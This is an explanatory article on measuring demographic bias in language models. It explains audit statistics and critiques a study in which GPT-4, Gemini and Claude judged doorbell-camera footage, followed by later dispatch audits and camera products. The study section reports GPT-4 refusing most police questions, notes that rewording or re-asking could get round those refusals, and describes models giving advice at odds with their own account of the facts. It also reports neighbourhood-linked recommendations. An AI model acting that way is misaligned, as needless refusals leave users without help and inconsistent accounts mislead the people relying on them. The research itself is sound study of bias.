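# Demographic and contextual bias in the recommendations, judgements and narratives of language models

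## What demographic bias in a model's output means and how it is measured

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, give advice and write. People consult them about their health, pay and legal rights, and researchers and firms are testing them on decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. Demographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's output that depends on the group a person or place appears to belong to, when the group should make no difference. It can occur even if the input does not state a race or sex, because a name, dialect, neighbourhood or past conversation can also signal a group. Any such signal, including a stated identity, is called a demographic cue.

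Suppose a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks a model whether to see a doctor, yes or no. In one prompt, a line of stored memory gives the user's name as Tyrone. A second prompt is identical except that the name is Greg. The model is biased if, over many such cases, it tends to advise Greg to see a doctor and Tyrone not to. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used the Tyrone prompt as one example among 14.8 million in an experiment on names and other cues.

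A single mismatched pair is weak evidence of bias, though, because a model picks its words partly at random, and the same prompt can produce "yes" in one run and "no" in the next. Small changes in wording can also change the result. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for "5" projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of educational and engineering answers differed between two user names, but it was the same for both when they changed "5" to "some".

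Bias can appear in three kinds of output. A recommendation is advice, such as to see a doctor, ask for a certain salary or call the police. A judgement is a score or decision about a person or place, such as a rating of a job applicant from 1 to 5. A narrative portrays a person or a group, for example in a story written on request. Recommendations and judgements can usually be reduced to a number or a yes-or-no answer, which an auditor can compare directly. Narratives have to be read and interpreted, so Eloundou and colleagues used a second language model to compare pairs of responses and mark those that reinforced a harmful stereotype. They subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes (such as when the woman gets an answer about engineering and the man gets one about teaching) from the rate of harmful ones, because chance alone produces some of each. Human raters agreed closely with the second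 model on gender and less well on race.

### When a difference is justified

The correct answer to a question sometimes differs between groups. The compulsory draft in the United States, for example, applies to men and not to women, and a model that answers otherwise is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were built on the assumption that any difference in treatment is a fault. Their own test set pairs questions whose correct answer depends on the group with questions whose answer does not. In one question where the group matters, a shop bans headwear and the model must say which item the shop could refuse to allow at an interview. The answer is the baseball cap and not the hijab, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

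Wang and colleagues also separate descriptive questions, which can be answered with facts, from normative ones, which depend on values that the test's designer has to supply. People can reasonably object to the normative ones. For example, the well-known benchmark DiscrimEval counts it as discrimination if a model's advice on whether to go on a date changes with the other person's age or gender, though many people would not call that unfair.

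A finding of bias always rests on a prior claim that the cue is irrelevant, and good audits choose cases where that claim is easy to defend. Tonneau and colleagues restricted their medical questions to symptoms for which the right advice does not depend on race or sex. Their salary questions already state the job, company, city, education and experience, so a name should not affect the answer. Irrelevance is harder to establish in open-ended chat. Eloundou and colleagues present one argument for ignoring names, that nobody can reliably infer a person's demographics from them, and one for using them, that tailoring answers to the likely user might serve users better on average. For medical or legal advice, the first argument seems much stronger than the second, because a wrong guess harms the user.

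### The résumé experiment and the two designs

The standard way to test for bias comes from labour economics. Economists had long compared the pay and employment of White and Black workers with similar recorded skills, but employers see more of an applicant than surveys record, so any remaining gap might reflect differences the researchers could not see. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem by sending nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name.

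The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates, and people in public places in Chicago then said what race each name suggested. The study excluded Maurice and Jerome because many of these people did not see them as distinctively African-American, although the birth records showed that they were.

In a 2004 study, résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. That gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase from eight extra years of experience. A better résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. The study assigned names at random, so the names caused the overall gap. British researchers had sent out matched applications of this sort since around 1970, but audits of language models usually cite the 2004 study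 as their precedent.

A counterfactual audit applies the same logic to a model by changing only the demographic cue in the input and comparing the outputs. It improves on the résumé experiment in one respect, because an auditor can repeatedly give a model the same file under both names, while an employer in the experiment saw a different résumé under each name.

An observational study uses real, unaltered material and adjusts for other factors by regression, a statistical method that estimates how the output varies with one factor while the other recorded factors stay constant. It suits cues that researchers cannot change in isolation, such as the look of a street. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used this approach with home surveillance videos in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, and they acknowledge that they did not control for clothing, facial expression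 or objects in view.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows what swapping demographic details adds to a comparison of raw scores. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district from 1 to 5, and first compared the share of each group at or above a cut-off, without any adjustment. With a cut-off of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. With a cut-off of 4 the order reversed, and with 3 the groups were nearly level. None of these comparisons could show bias, because the applicants may have differed in their qualifications. The researchers then produced eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Across eight models, the female versions scored moderately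 higher than the male ones, and the Asian, Black and Hispanic versions generally scored moderately higher than the White ones. Qualifications cannot explain these differences, because they were the same in every version of an application.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that when changing a name changes a model's answer, this demonstrates influence within the model, not causation in the outside world. The test also measures the effect of the name, which is not quite the same as the effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that their names might signal social class, but found little relation between callbacks and the education of mothers who chose each name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test set for hiring, lending and medical triage, still describes such names as a coarse proxy mixed up with socioeconomic status. A test that finds no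 bias covers only the cue that was changed. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deletes names before rating applicants would pass any name test, even if other details in the file still revealed the group and affected the score.

### Group gap, flip rate and noise floor

The most direct measure is the group gap, the average difference in a model's output between two groups on otherwise identical inputs. Write yᵢ(A) for the output on case i with a cue for group A, and yᵢ(B) for the output with a cue for group B. Over n cases:

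group gap = (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ(B) − yᵢ(A)]

For a yes-or-no question, the gap between two versions of a case is the difference in how often the model answers "yes". Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used a White man as the reference patient. Where the software allowed, they also gave both versions of a case the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random draws, which removes some of the noise.

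Many audits report a flip rate instead, the share of answers that change when the cue changes:

flip rate = (number of cases where yᵢ(A) ≠ yᵢ(B)) / n

Some of those answers would have changed anyway. The noise floor is the share of answers that change when the same input runs again unchanged:

noise floor = (pairs of identical runs that disagree) / (all pairs of identical runs)

If a model answers "yes" to a case with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This rate, the instability floor, is zero when the answer never varies, 32% when p is 0.8, and 50% when p is 0.5. A low floor doesn't mean the answers are good, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

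Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out exactly how the flip rate and the floor relate. Suppose the chance of "yes" on some case is p under one name and q under the other. With one run each, the answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and a line of algebra turns this into

expected flip rate = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The first part is the noise floor, averaged over the two names. The second is the square of the name's effect, so a small effect barely raises the flip rate. If a name raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 60% in every case, the group gap is 10 percentage points but the flip rate is only 1 point above the floor. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore poor evidence of fairness. If an auditor measures the floor under only one name, the flip rate can even fall below it when the effect is real. For example, when the chance goes from 70% to 80%,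 the floor under the first name is 42% and the expected flip rate is 38%.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, swapping the name changes 120 answers, a flip rate of 12%. Rerunning the cases with nothing changed alters 90 answers, averaged over both names, which gives a noise floor of 9%. The excess over the noise floor is 30 answers, or 3 percentage points.

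An excess of 30 answers could come from 30 cases in which the name always determines the answer, or from 120 cases in which it raises the chance of "yes" from zero to one half, because each of those 120 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected excess. The excess therefore doesn't establish how many cases the name affected, and only repeated runs of each case under each name could distinguish these possibilities. If we treat the two counts as independent samples, the 95% interval for the excess runs from about 3 to 57 answers, which is modest evidence that the name affects at least some answers.

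The excess also doesn't show which group benefits. Suppose that 90 of the 120 changed answers went from "no" to "yes" when the name changed from group A to group B, and 30 went the other way. The group gap is then (90 − 30)/1,000, or 6 points in favour of group B. If the answers had split 60 to 60, the flip rate would be the same but the gap would be zero. McNemar's test uses only the changed answers and checks whether they split as evenly as fair coin tosses would. A 90 to 30 split would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. A 60 to 60 split gives no sign of an average gap, though the name could still help group A in some kinds of case and group B in others.

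The résumé experiment had a similar pattern. About 12% of advertisements led to unequal treatment, with 8.4% favouring the White-sounding names and 3.5% the African-American-sounding ones. The 12% total alone does not show this difference.

### Many comparisons, and results that show nothing

An excess of 30 in the invented audit would occur by luck about 3 times in 100 if the name had no effect, which is below the usual threshold of 5 in 100. But audits seldom make only one comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planned 36 in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, testing four group contrasts in three fields with three ways of asking. If no name had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies, enough to expect about 69 false alarms if there were no real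 effects.

A multiplicity correction sets a stricter threshold to allow for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 36 tests the threshold falls to about 0.0014, and the invented result would fail by a wide margin. Bonferroni's method misses many real effects when there are hundreds of tests, so auditors often prefer Holm's method or the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Holm's method relaxes the threshold step by step, starting from the smallest p-value. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings.

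Strict thresholds make null results common. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) distinguishes two things a null result can mean, "no evidence of a difference" and "evidence of no meaningful difference". To claim the second, a researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then checks that the whole 90% interval around the estimate lies inside that margin. The end of the interval farther from zero is an equivalence bound, a limit on how large an undetected effect could still be. In the invented audit with its 60-to-60 split, the bound on the group gap is about 1.8 percentage points, which is low enough to rule out a gap of 5 points but not a gap of 1 point.

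Auditors can also test their method by planting a disparity of known size in the data and checking whether the method detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of patients, they measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero.

The same audit can rule out a sizeable bias in one output but not in another. In the pain study, Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than one point in rated pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Their first study also detected no difference between patients in recommendations for a strong opioid, but it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

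## The Ring doorbell study: when models recommended calling the police

Jain and colleagues used footage from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras for their observational study. They showed it to GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.0 from Google and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. All three were vision-language models, which accept images or video frames as well as text. Newer models replaced them long ago, so a current model might answer quite differently.

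The researchers were studying what they call norm inconsistency, which occurs when a model applies different norms to similar situations. For example, it might recommend calling the police for a theft in one neighbourhood but not for a nearly identical theft in another. The term also covers cases where a model's recommendation does not fit its own account of the facts, such as when it answers that no crime is happening but still advises calling the police. A "yes" to the police question counts as flagging the video.

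### Race and the Neighbors app

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, runs a social network called Neighbors, where camera owners share short clips with people who live nearby. Police departments can sign up to receive alerts about the posts. Dana Calacci, one of the study's three authors, collected the study's posts in 2020 for earlier research. In that research, *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022) mapped the use of doorbell cameras across the continental United States and looked closely at Los Angeles. They found that users present the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious, and that a neighbourhood's racial make-up has a significant effect on how often its residents post. They also found some evidence of "racial gatekeeping", in which residents use the app to mark who does and does not belong in a neighbourhood, particularly in white areas of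 Los Angeles that border non-white ones.

Journalists reached similar conclusions with simpler methods. Vice's *Amazon's Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops* describes a review of more than 100 posts around the outlet's Brooklyn office, in which most of the people reported as suspicious were people of colour. The review covered one small area and had no count of who normally walks past those doors. The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023) used Calacci's full set of more than 870,000 posts. In Los Angeles, the richer neighbourhoods had 3.5 posts per 1,000 residents in 2019 and the poorest had 0.5. Crime does not explain the difference, because vehicle break-ins were not significantly related to income and poorer areas reported far more simple assaults. Los Angeles was not typical, since only four of the cities studied had significantly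 more posts in richer areas, while 13 had no significant relationship and five had the reverse.

Many posts describe no crime. Vo (2022) notes in *Is the Next Misinformation Crisis Fear-Based and Local?* that suspicious behaviour was the second most common subject in the Los Angeles posts, after package theft. The Markup read a random sample of 1,000 Neighbors alerts to the Los Angeles police and found that over 30% described no criminal activity, although Ring had told police that it forwarded only posts classified as crime.

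So the posts include only the recordings that residents chose to share, and sharing habits vary from one neighbourhood to another. All the videos in the model study also predate the more than 100 changes that Ring made to its products and policies after a civil rights audit, according to Policing Project's *Ring Neighbors Makes Major Changes to Its Interactions With Police* (2021).

### 928 videos and two questions

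Calacci's collection contained 519,027 videos from 2016 to 2020. Jain and colleagues used only clips from 2019 in the metropolitan areas of Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, which had the most posts. Each clip had to last less than a minute and show exactly one person, so that every video had a single skin tone and sex to analyse.

Two paid online workers then labelled each video, and a third joined when they disagreed, which happened in 40% of cases. They recorded what the person in the video did, whether it was day or night, and the person's sex and skin tone. They rated skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers reduced to light (steps 1 to 3) and dark (4 to 6). Random sampling produced few dark-skinned subjects, so the researchers watched more videos and added some that seemed to show one. These additions made up 15% of the final sample. The workers labelled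 1,500 videos, of which 928 met every condition.

The workers saw a crime in 365 of the 928 videos (about 39%): 232 thefts, 71 attempted or actual break-ins to homes and 62 to vehicles. The other videos showed someone waiting at the door (304), going to the door and leaving at once (177) or talking to the resident (82). Most subjects were men (751) and most had light skin (660).

Every post came with a location rounded to the nearest street intersection. The researchers matched each location to a census tract, a small US statistical area, and looked up the tract's share of white residents, median age, median household income, home prices and share of owner-occupied homes. 536 videos came from majority-white tracts and 392 from tracts where less than half of residents were white, which the study calls majority-minority. The models received none of this information.

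The models received still frames from each video. The researchers took one frame per second, kept up to 10 from the part of the clip with a person in it, and shrank each to 512 by 512 pixels. They told the models that the frames showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" In both cases, they requested a yes or no and a reason. Each model answered each question three times per video, with its randomness set low, giving 2,784 responses per question.

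The researchers sorted the responses into "yes", "no", ambiguous responses such as "It depends", and refusals such as "I'm sorry I can't assist with this request." Only GPT-4 refused. In their main analysis, they left out the refusals and counted ambiguous responses as not flagging the video.

Every visitor was described as "unfamiliar", including people who looked like delivery workers. This may have influenced the results by making a call to the police seem more reasonable. The researchers used the same wording throughout, so they could not measure its effect.

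### What the models answered about crime and about the police

The models rarely answered "yes" when asked whether a video showed a crime. Gemini never did, and about 90% of its responses were ambiguous. GPT-4 answered "yes" 10 times, always for a video in which the human labellers had also seen a crime. Claude answered "yes" 337 times, in about 12% of its responses, and 148 of those answers were for videos in which the labellers saw no crime.

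Gemini recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses, Claude in 44%, and GPT-4 in 20% of the responses in which it gave an answer. Gemini never answered "yes" to the crime question, so all 1,284 of its recommendations to call the police came without one. The same must be true of at least 900 of Claude's 1,237 recommendations and at least 99 of GPT-4's 109.

A model can consistently say that no crime is happening and still recommend calling the police. A resident might reasonably report someone who is trying door handles before any crime is certain, or report a theft that is already over. One of the paper's examples is harder to defend, because GPT-4's description of the facts changed with the question, as did its advice. When asked about crime, it described a person "simply standing near the door" and looking at some papers. When asked about the police, it described the same person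 as lingering suspiciously and going through what looked like someone else's mail. The authors acknowledge that they did not fully explore what the models understood of the videos. In MIT News' *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*, Jain suggests that the mismatch may also have arisen because the companies had restricted what their models could say about crime.

Of the no-crime videos it answered, GPT-4 recommended calling the police for 11.9%, compared with 38.5% for Gemini and 43.0% for Claude. When there was a crime, the rates rose to 39%, 58% and 47%. Claude's advice barely depended on whether a crime had taken place. The paper reports Claude's difference of 3.5 percentage points as significant, but that test counts three runs of the same video as independent observations. A regression in the paper's appendix groups the runs by video, and its estimate of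 the difference is about as large as the standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The counts in the appendix also show which activities each model flagged:

| What the person did | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited at the door | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| Went to the door and left at once | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| Talked to the resident | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Stole a package or other item | 28% | 52% | 44% |
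| Tried to break into a vehicle | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| Tried to break into the home | 78% | 57% | 59% |

*Share of responses that recommended calling the police, without GPT-4's refusals.*

GPT-4's pattern is the easiest to defend, although each of its figures for break-ins is based on fewer than 30 answers. Gemini flagged people who came to the door and left more often than it flagged thieves. Perhaps the two are hard to tell apart in a few small stills, since both involve someone approaching a house and hurrying off. Claude flagged visitors who talked to the resident slightly more often than it flagged thieves.

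All three models were more likely to flag night-time videos than daytime ones, by 33 to 48 percentage points after adjustment for the other recorded factors. Night can be a legitimate reason for concern, but for Gemini and Claude it had a larger effect than any difference in activity from the baseline of waiting at the door.

Jain and colleagues also compared the models' response types video by video. GPT-4 and Gemini disagreed in 30.4% of cases, Gemini and Claude in 65.4%, and GPT-4 and Claude in 76.8%. Claude's hedging explains part of this, since 44% of its responses to the police question were ambiguous and none of GPT-4's were. But if Gemini and Claude had given the same mix of answers distributed at random over the videos, they would have disagreed about 69% of the time. That is close to the observed 65.4%, so knowing Gemini's answer on a video would barely help to predict Claude's.

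Each model was much more consistent with itself. Repeated runs on the same video disagreed in 0.8% of cases for GPT-4, 5.4% for Claude and 9.9% for Gemini. The recorded factors together explained only 37% of the variance in GPT-4's decisions, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's, and the authors call it arbitrary that so much depends on something else. Jain suggested to MIT News that models may be learning only "arbitrary patterns or noise", but the answers changed too little between runs to be random in the ordinary sense. The models were mostly responding to something stable in the frames that the researchers had not recorded, and it is unknown whether it was relevant to calling the police.

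### Did the neighbourhood matter?

The finding by Jain and colleagues that drew the most attention was that the models were less likely to flag videos from whiter tracts, with activity, time of day, skin tone, sex and the other features of the tract held constant. The regression coefficient on the share of white residents was −0.31 for GPT-4, −0.16 for Gemini and −0.09 for Claude, and the first two were statistically significant. A coefficient of −0.31 means that the predicted chance of a flag is 31 percentage points lower in an entirely white tract than in one with no white residents. The difference is half as large between tracts that are 80% and 30% white, which is a more realistic comparison. The table shows these differences beside simpler comparisons from the same data.

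| | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in majority-white tracts | 17% | 47% | 44% |
| Flagged in majority-minority tracts | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| Gap in points (white minus minority), no adjustment | −8 | +1 | −1 |
| Gap in points, adjusted only for whether there was a crime | −4 | +5 | −1 |
| Difference in points between an 80% and a 30% white tract, fully adjusted | −16 | −8 | −5 |
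| 95% interval for the fully adjusted difference | −25 to −6 | −14 to −1 | −12 to +3 |

The paper concludes that models are more likely to recommend calling the police for videos from minority neighbourhoods, and TechCrunch repeated this without mentioning that the researchers had adjusted the figures. The raw figures clearly show this pattern only for GPT-4. Gemini recommended calling the police slightly more often for white neighbourhoods, and Claude's rates were nearly equal. When the researchers adjusted only for the presence of a crime, no model had a significant gap.

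Full adjustment can reveal a real effect that raw rates hide. If models were less likely to flag videos from white tracts but more likely to flag videos from areas with more owner-occupied homes, and white tracts had more of these homes, the two effects could cancel out in the raw rates. Gemini's results are consistent with this, since its flags rose significantly with the share of owner-occupied homes. But income, home prices, ownership and race tend to go together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. The researchers added all five tract measures at once and published no version with the white share alone. They also switched from a majority-white category to a continuous percentage, so a reader cannot tell which of these changes produced the result.

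The published regression also does not control for metropolitan area. Homes, porches and streets in New York look different from those in Los Angeles. If the white share of the tracts also differs between the three areas, part of the apparent effect of race could be due to the city.

Jain and colleagues did not expect a neighbourhood effect, and their regressions tested five tract measures in three models, which makes a chance finding more likely. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. GPT-4's result meets this threshold (p ≈ 0.002), but Gemini's does not (p ≈ 0.02). Claude's confidence interval includes both zero and a difference as large as Gemini's, so the study cannot establish that Claude was any less affected.

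Adding the five tract measures increased the explained share of variance by about 3 percentage points for GPT-4, 1 for Gemini and less than half a point for Claude. The neighbourhood therefore accounted for only a small part of the variation in the models' answers.

### Which group would a gap harm?

But when a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white tracts (64.7% of the time) than in majority-minority ones (51.8%). When there was no crime, the rates were almost the same, at 38% and 39%. A crime therefore raised the chance of a police recommendation more in majority-white tracts, and this difference remained significant at the 5% level when the researchers grouped the repeated runs by video.

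If homeowners relied on such a system for protection, this gap would disadvantage minority neighbourhoods, whose residents would less often be advised to report a real crime. The fully adjusted result suggests a different harm, in which people in minority neighbourhoods face more police calls overall. Both would be unfair and both could be called "bias", but they require opposite corrections. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern to Gemini for videos with a crime, with rates of 35.3% in white tracts and 42.4% in minority ones, though with so few answers a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

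### GPT-4's refusals

GPT-4 has the strongest neighbourhood result, but its data are the weakest because it refused to answer the police question in 2,246 of 2,784 responses (81%). It gave at least one answer for only 257 of the 928 videos.

Jain and colleagues set the refusals aside because they contain no judgement about the video and a company could get around them by rewording the question or asking again. Their data support the second reason, since GPT-4 answered 19% of individual requests but answered at least once in three attempts for 28% of videos.

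GPT-4 refused more often for videos recorded at night and videos of someone breaking into a home. It also refused somewhat more often for videos from tracts with fewer white residents, although this association falls just short of the usual significance threshold. The videos it answered are therefore not representative of the full set. If GPT-4 refused a larger share of the harmless-looking videos from minority tracts than from white ones, the remaining minority videos would look more suspicious on average, and a neighbourhood gap would appear among the answers even if the neighbourhood had no effect on them. The opposite could also have happened, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one.

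GPT-4's refusals explain very little of why it flagged fewer videos than the other two models. The paper suggests that they may also account for this difference, because GPT-4 refused more often when a video showed a crime (in 85% of responses, against 78% when it did not). (The paper's text gives the share of refused videos that show a crime as 21.4%, but its counts imply 41%.) If GPT-4 had answered equally often in both cases and flagged at the same rates, however, its overall figure would have risen only from about 20% to 22%. It seems to have been more reluctant than the other two models to recommend the police.

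### Skin tone, and what else was in the frame

The researchers expected skin tone to matter more than location. After adjustment, GPT-4 was 1 percentage point less likely to flag a dark-skinned person than a light-skinned one, Gemini was 6 points less likely and Claude was 4 points more likely. Only Gemini's difference was significant, and it went against the usual stereotype. Gemini gave ambiguous responses 9 points more often for dark-skinned subjects, which accounts for its lower rate of "yes" answers for them.

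The authors suspect that developers worked specifically on skin-tone bias, and they argue that tests for expected biases will miss unexpected ones. They may be right, but the evidence that skin-tone bias is absent is limited. For both GPT-4 and Claude the equivalence bound is about 9 percentage points, so the data rule out only very large effects and leave open a difference of 5 points, which would matter a great deal in a system monitoring millions of doors.

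If the models did respond to the neighbourhood, they must have inferred it from the pictures, which show little more than a few yards in front of a door. Jain suggested to MIT News that the background might be responsible. A model could associate certain porches, fences or streets with a particular kind of area and with crime.

To compare the reasons the models gave, the researchers ranked phrases of three to five words by how much more likely they were to appear in responses about one type of tract than the other. For white tracts, GPT-4's distinctive phrases included "appears to be delivery" and "high visibility vest". For minority tracts, Gemini's included "casing the property" and Claude's included "individual lurking near someone".

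These lists are suggestive but weak evidence of bias. Some phrases would rank highest for each group by chance alone, and the paper gives no significance tests for them. The lists are also mixed. Gemini's typical phrases for white tracts include "house for burglary" and "suspicious and could indicate", while Claude's for minority tracts include "clear evidence of any illegal", presumably from sentences saying there was no such evidence.

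The delivery phrases also point to a more ordinary explanation. GPT-4 may have mentioned high-visibility vests more often in white tracts because more of the people in those videos were wearing them. The labels would not capture this, because a courier in uniform and a stranger in a hood both count as waiting at the door. If residents of whiter tracts posted more videos of delivery workers, a model that sensibly ignores delivery workers would flag fewer videos from those tracts. This is plausible because Calacci's earlier research found that neighbourhoods use the app differently. The study did not control for clothing or objects, so this explanation is about as good as the explanation that the model associates race with place.

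A better test would show the same person doing the same thing in front of different homes. Edited or staged footage could do this, though Jain and colleagues doubt that anyone could change how white a neighbourhood looks without also changing how wealthy it looks.

There is strong evidence that, with this wording, the models' advice about calling the police did not match their answers about crime, and that the models disagreed with one another. GPT-4's advice was probably linked to the racial make-up of the tract in the videos it answered, but the cause is unclear. The evidence of a link is tentative for Gemini. The study found no link for Claude but could not rule one out.

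### What people would have done

The study has no human baseline. Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police over harmless videos around 40% of the time, and the authors think it unlikely that residents would call that often. That sounds right, but they could have checked it at little cost by also asking the people they paid to label the videos whether they would call the police. Those people already answered up to nine questions about each video.

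People chose to post these videos on an app largely devoted to crime and safety, so even the crime-free ones probably look more suspicious than ordinary doorbell footage. A model that flags 40% of them might flag a much smaller share of the visits a camera records in a normal week.

Sola and Kubrin (2023), in *Making the call*, ran a partly comparable experiment with people. They played recorded scenes to 2,038 US residents and asked how much they wanted to call the police. The recordings described the people involved as young Black men or young White men, and the events were either more serious or milder and more ambiguous. On average, race had no direct effect on the desire to call the police, although the researchers had expected it to matter, particularly in the ambiguous scenes. But when the scene involved young Black men, very conservative participants had a stronger desire to call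 the police than moderates did, and very liberal participants had a weaker one.

The average hid disagreement between groups of people, so there may be no single human norm for a model to match. The experiment cannot show whether the three models were more or less biased than a typical resident, because it did not vary the neighbourhood and it measured a wish rather than a yes-or-no decision.

### A later test with emergency calls

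There appears to be no published rerun of the Ring experiment on current models. The nearest later test is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a counterfactual audit that uses text instead of video. The researchers gave 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 15 pairs of transcripts of invented emergency calls. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from no police response (1) to an immediate specialised response (5). In the pairs about race, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one transcript and did not mention race in the other.

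When the call described violence in progress, the cues shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels in either direction. In less clear situations, such as an abandoned bag or a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels. Race had a smaller effect than the other two kinds of cue, religious appearance and gender, and its direction varied. In English, describing an aggressive drunk outside a bar as Black raised the priority by an average of 0.12 levels, while describing a man who had followed the caller home as Black lowered it by 0.22.

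The results for religion were just as uneven. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority when he left a bag in a subway station and lowered it when he loitered near a monument. In English, Claude lowered the priority of the monument call by 1.7 levels. A model that simply amplified stereotypes would have raised the priority in both cases. Training against prejudice may have led some models to overcorrect, but the experiment did not test this.

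The study's published p-values are probably too small. Guey and colleagues ran each transcript 30 times with the randomness turned off, and the runs differed only in which of ten pairs of opening and closing phrases surrounded the call. The 30 runs therefore contain much less information than 30 independent observations. The larger shifts, of a whole level or more in some models, do not depend on the significance tests.

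The effects were concentrated in unclear cases, which could help to explain the Ring results, since most of the doorbell videos showed someone whose intentions were hard to judge from a few stills. But in the experiment with calls, the callers stated race and religion outright and the location was the same in both versions of every call, so it did not test whether a newer model would respond to the look of a neighbourhood.

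## Later models and products that interpret surveillance footage

Jain and colleagues asked their models directly whether to call the police. A commercial camera system goes through several steps before that decision. Software picks out the frames worth analysing, a model describes them, the same model or another judges whether anything is wrong, the system decides whether to send an alert, and a resident or police officer decides what to do. A demographic cue can affect any of these steps, and errors carry over to later steps. Researchers have measured group differences at some steps, but mostly with photographs or computer-generated people instead of real footage.

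### What home cameras do in 2026

Ring and Google both sell subscriptions that turn footage into text. In June 2025, Amazon launched Ring's Video Descriptions, which writes a short account of each motion event, and by August 2026 it had extended the feature to more regions (Amazon, 2025). Ring also offers Familiar Faces, which recognises frequent visitors; Single Event Alert, which groups similar motion into one notification; and Unusual Event Alert, which learns what is normal for a home and notifies the owner of anything out of the ordinary (Ring, 2026).

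Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a similar set of features for Nest cameras: written descriptions, notifications based on them, a daily summary, and a search tool that answers questions about past events. Google's examples use neutral wording for strangers. One mentions only "a person", and another describes a visitor by the colour of their T-shirt. If a customer has named a familiar face, the text uses the name.

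These features describe, recognise and sort events, and none of them recommends calling the police. The results of the Ring study therefore don't directly apply to them, since the resident draws the conclusion. But calling an event unusual is already a judgement, and the choice of verb can steer the reader, because "waiting" and "lingering" can fit the same few seconds of video. Some outputs also trigger actions without a person reviewing them first. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* covers features that link cameras to other devices in the home.

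We know of no public demographic audit of these Ring and Google features, though one may exist. The evidence on group differences comes from research systems, which may behave differently from the products.

### Finding people and choosing frames

A camera system has to detect a person before a model can describe them. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by ethnic group and sex, and trained YOLOv5, a common detection program, to find the faces in them. YOLOv5 performed notably worse on Black people's faces. Leaving Black faces out of the training data widened the disparity more than leaving out any other group did.

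A home camera with the same weakness would more often fail to recognise a Black resident at the door and would report a stranger instead. Poor pictures could add to the problem, since 9to5Google (2025) reports that Google's face recognition now filters out blurry or incomplete shots. However, Moussi and colleagues tested a detector they had trained themselves, and a system that looks for whole bodies might not share its weakness.

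Face recognition also affects people who never chose to use it. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it removes an unnamed person's profile if the camera does not detect them again within the customer's video storage period (30 to 180 days). A courier who visits every week could therefore stay in the system indefinitely.

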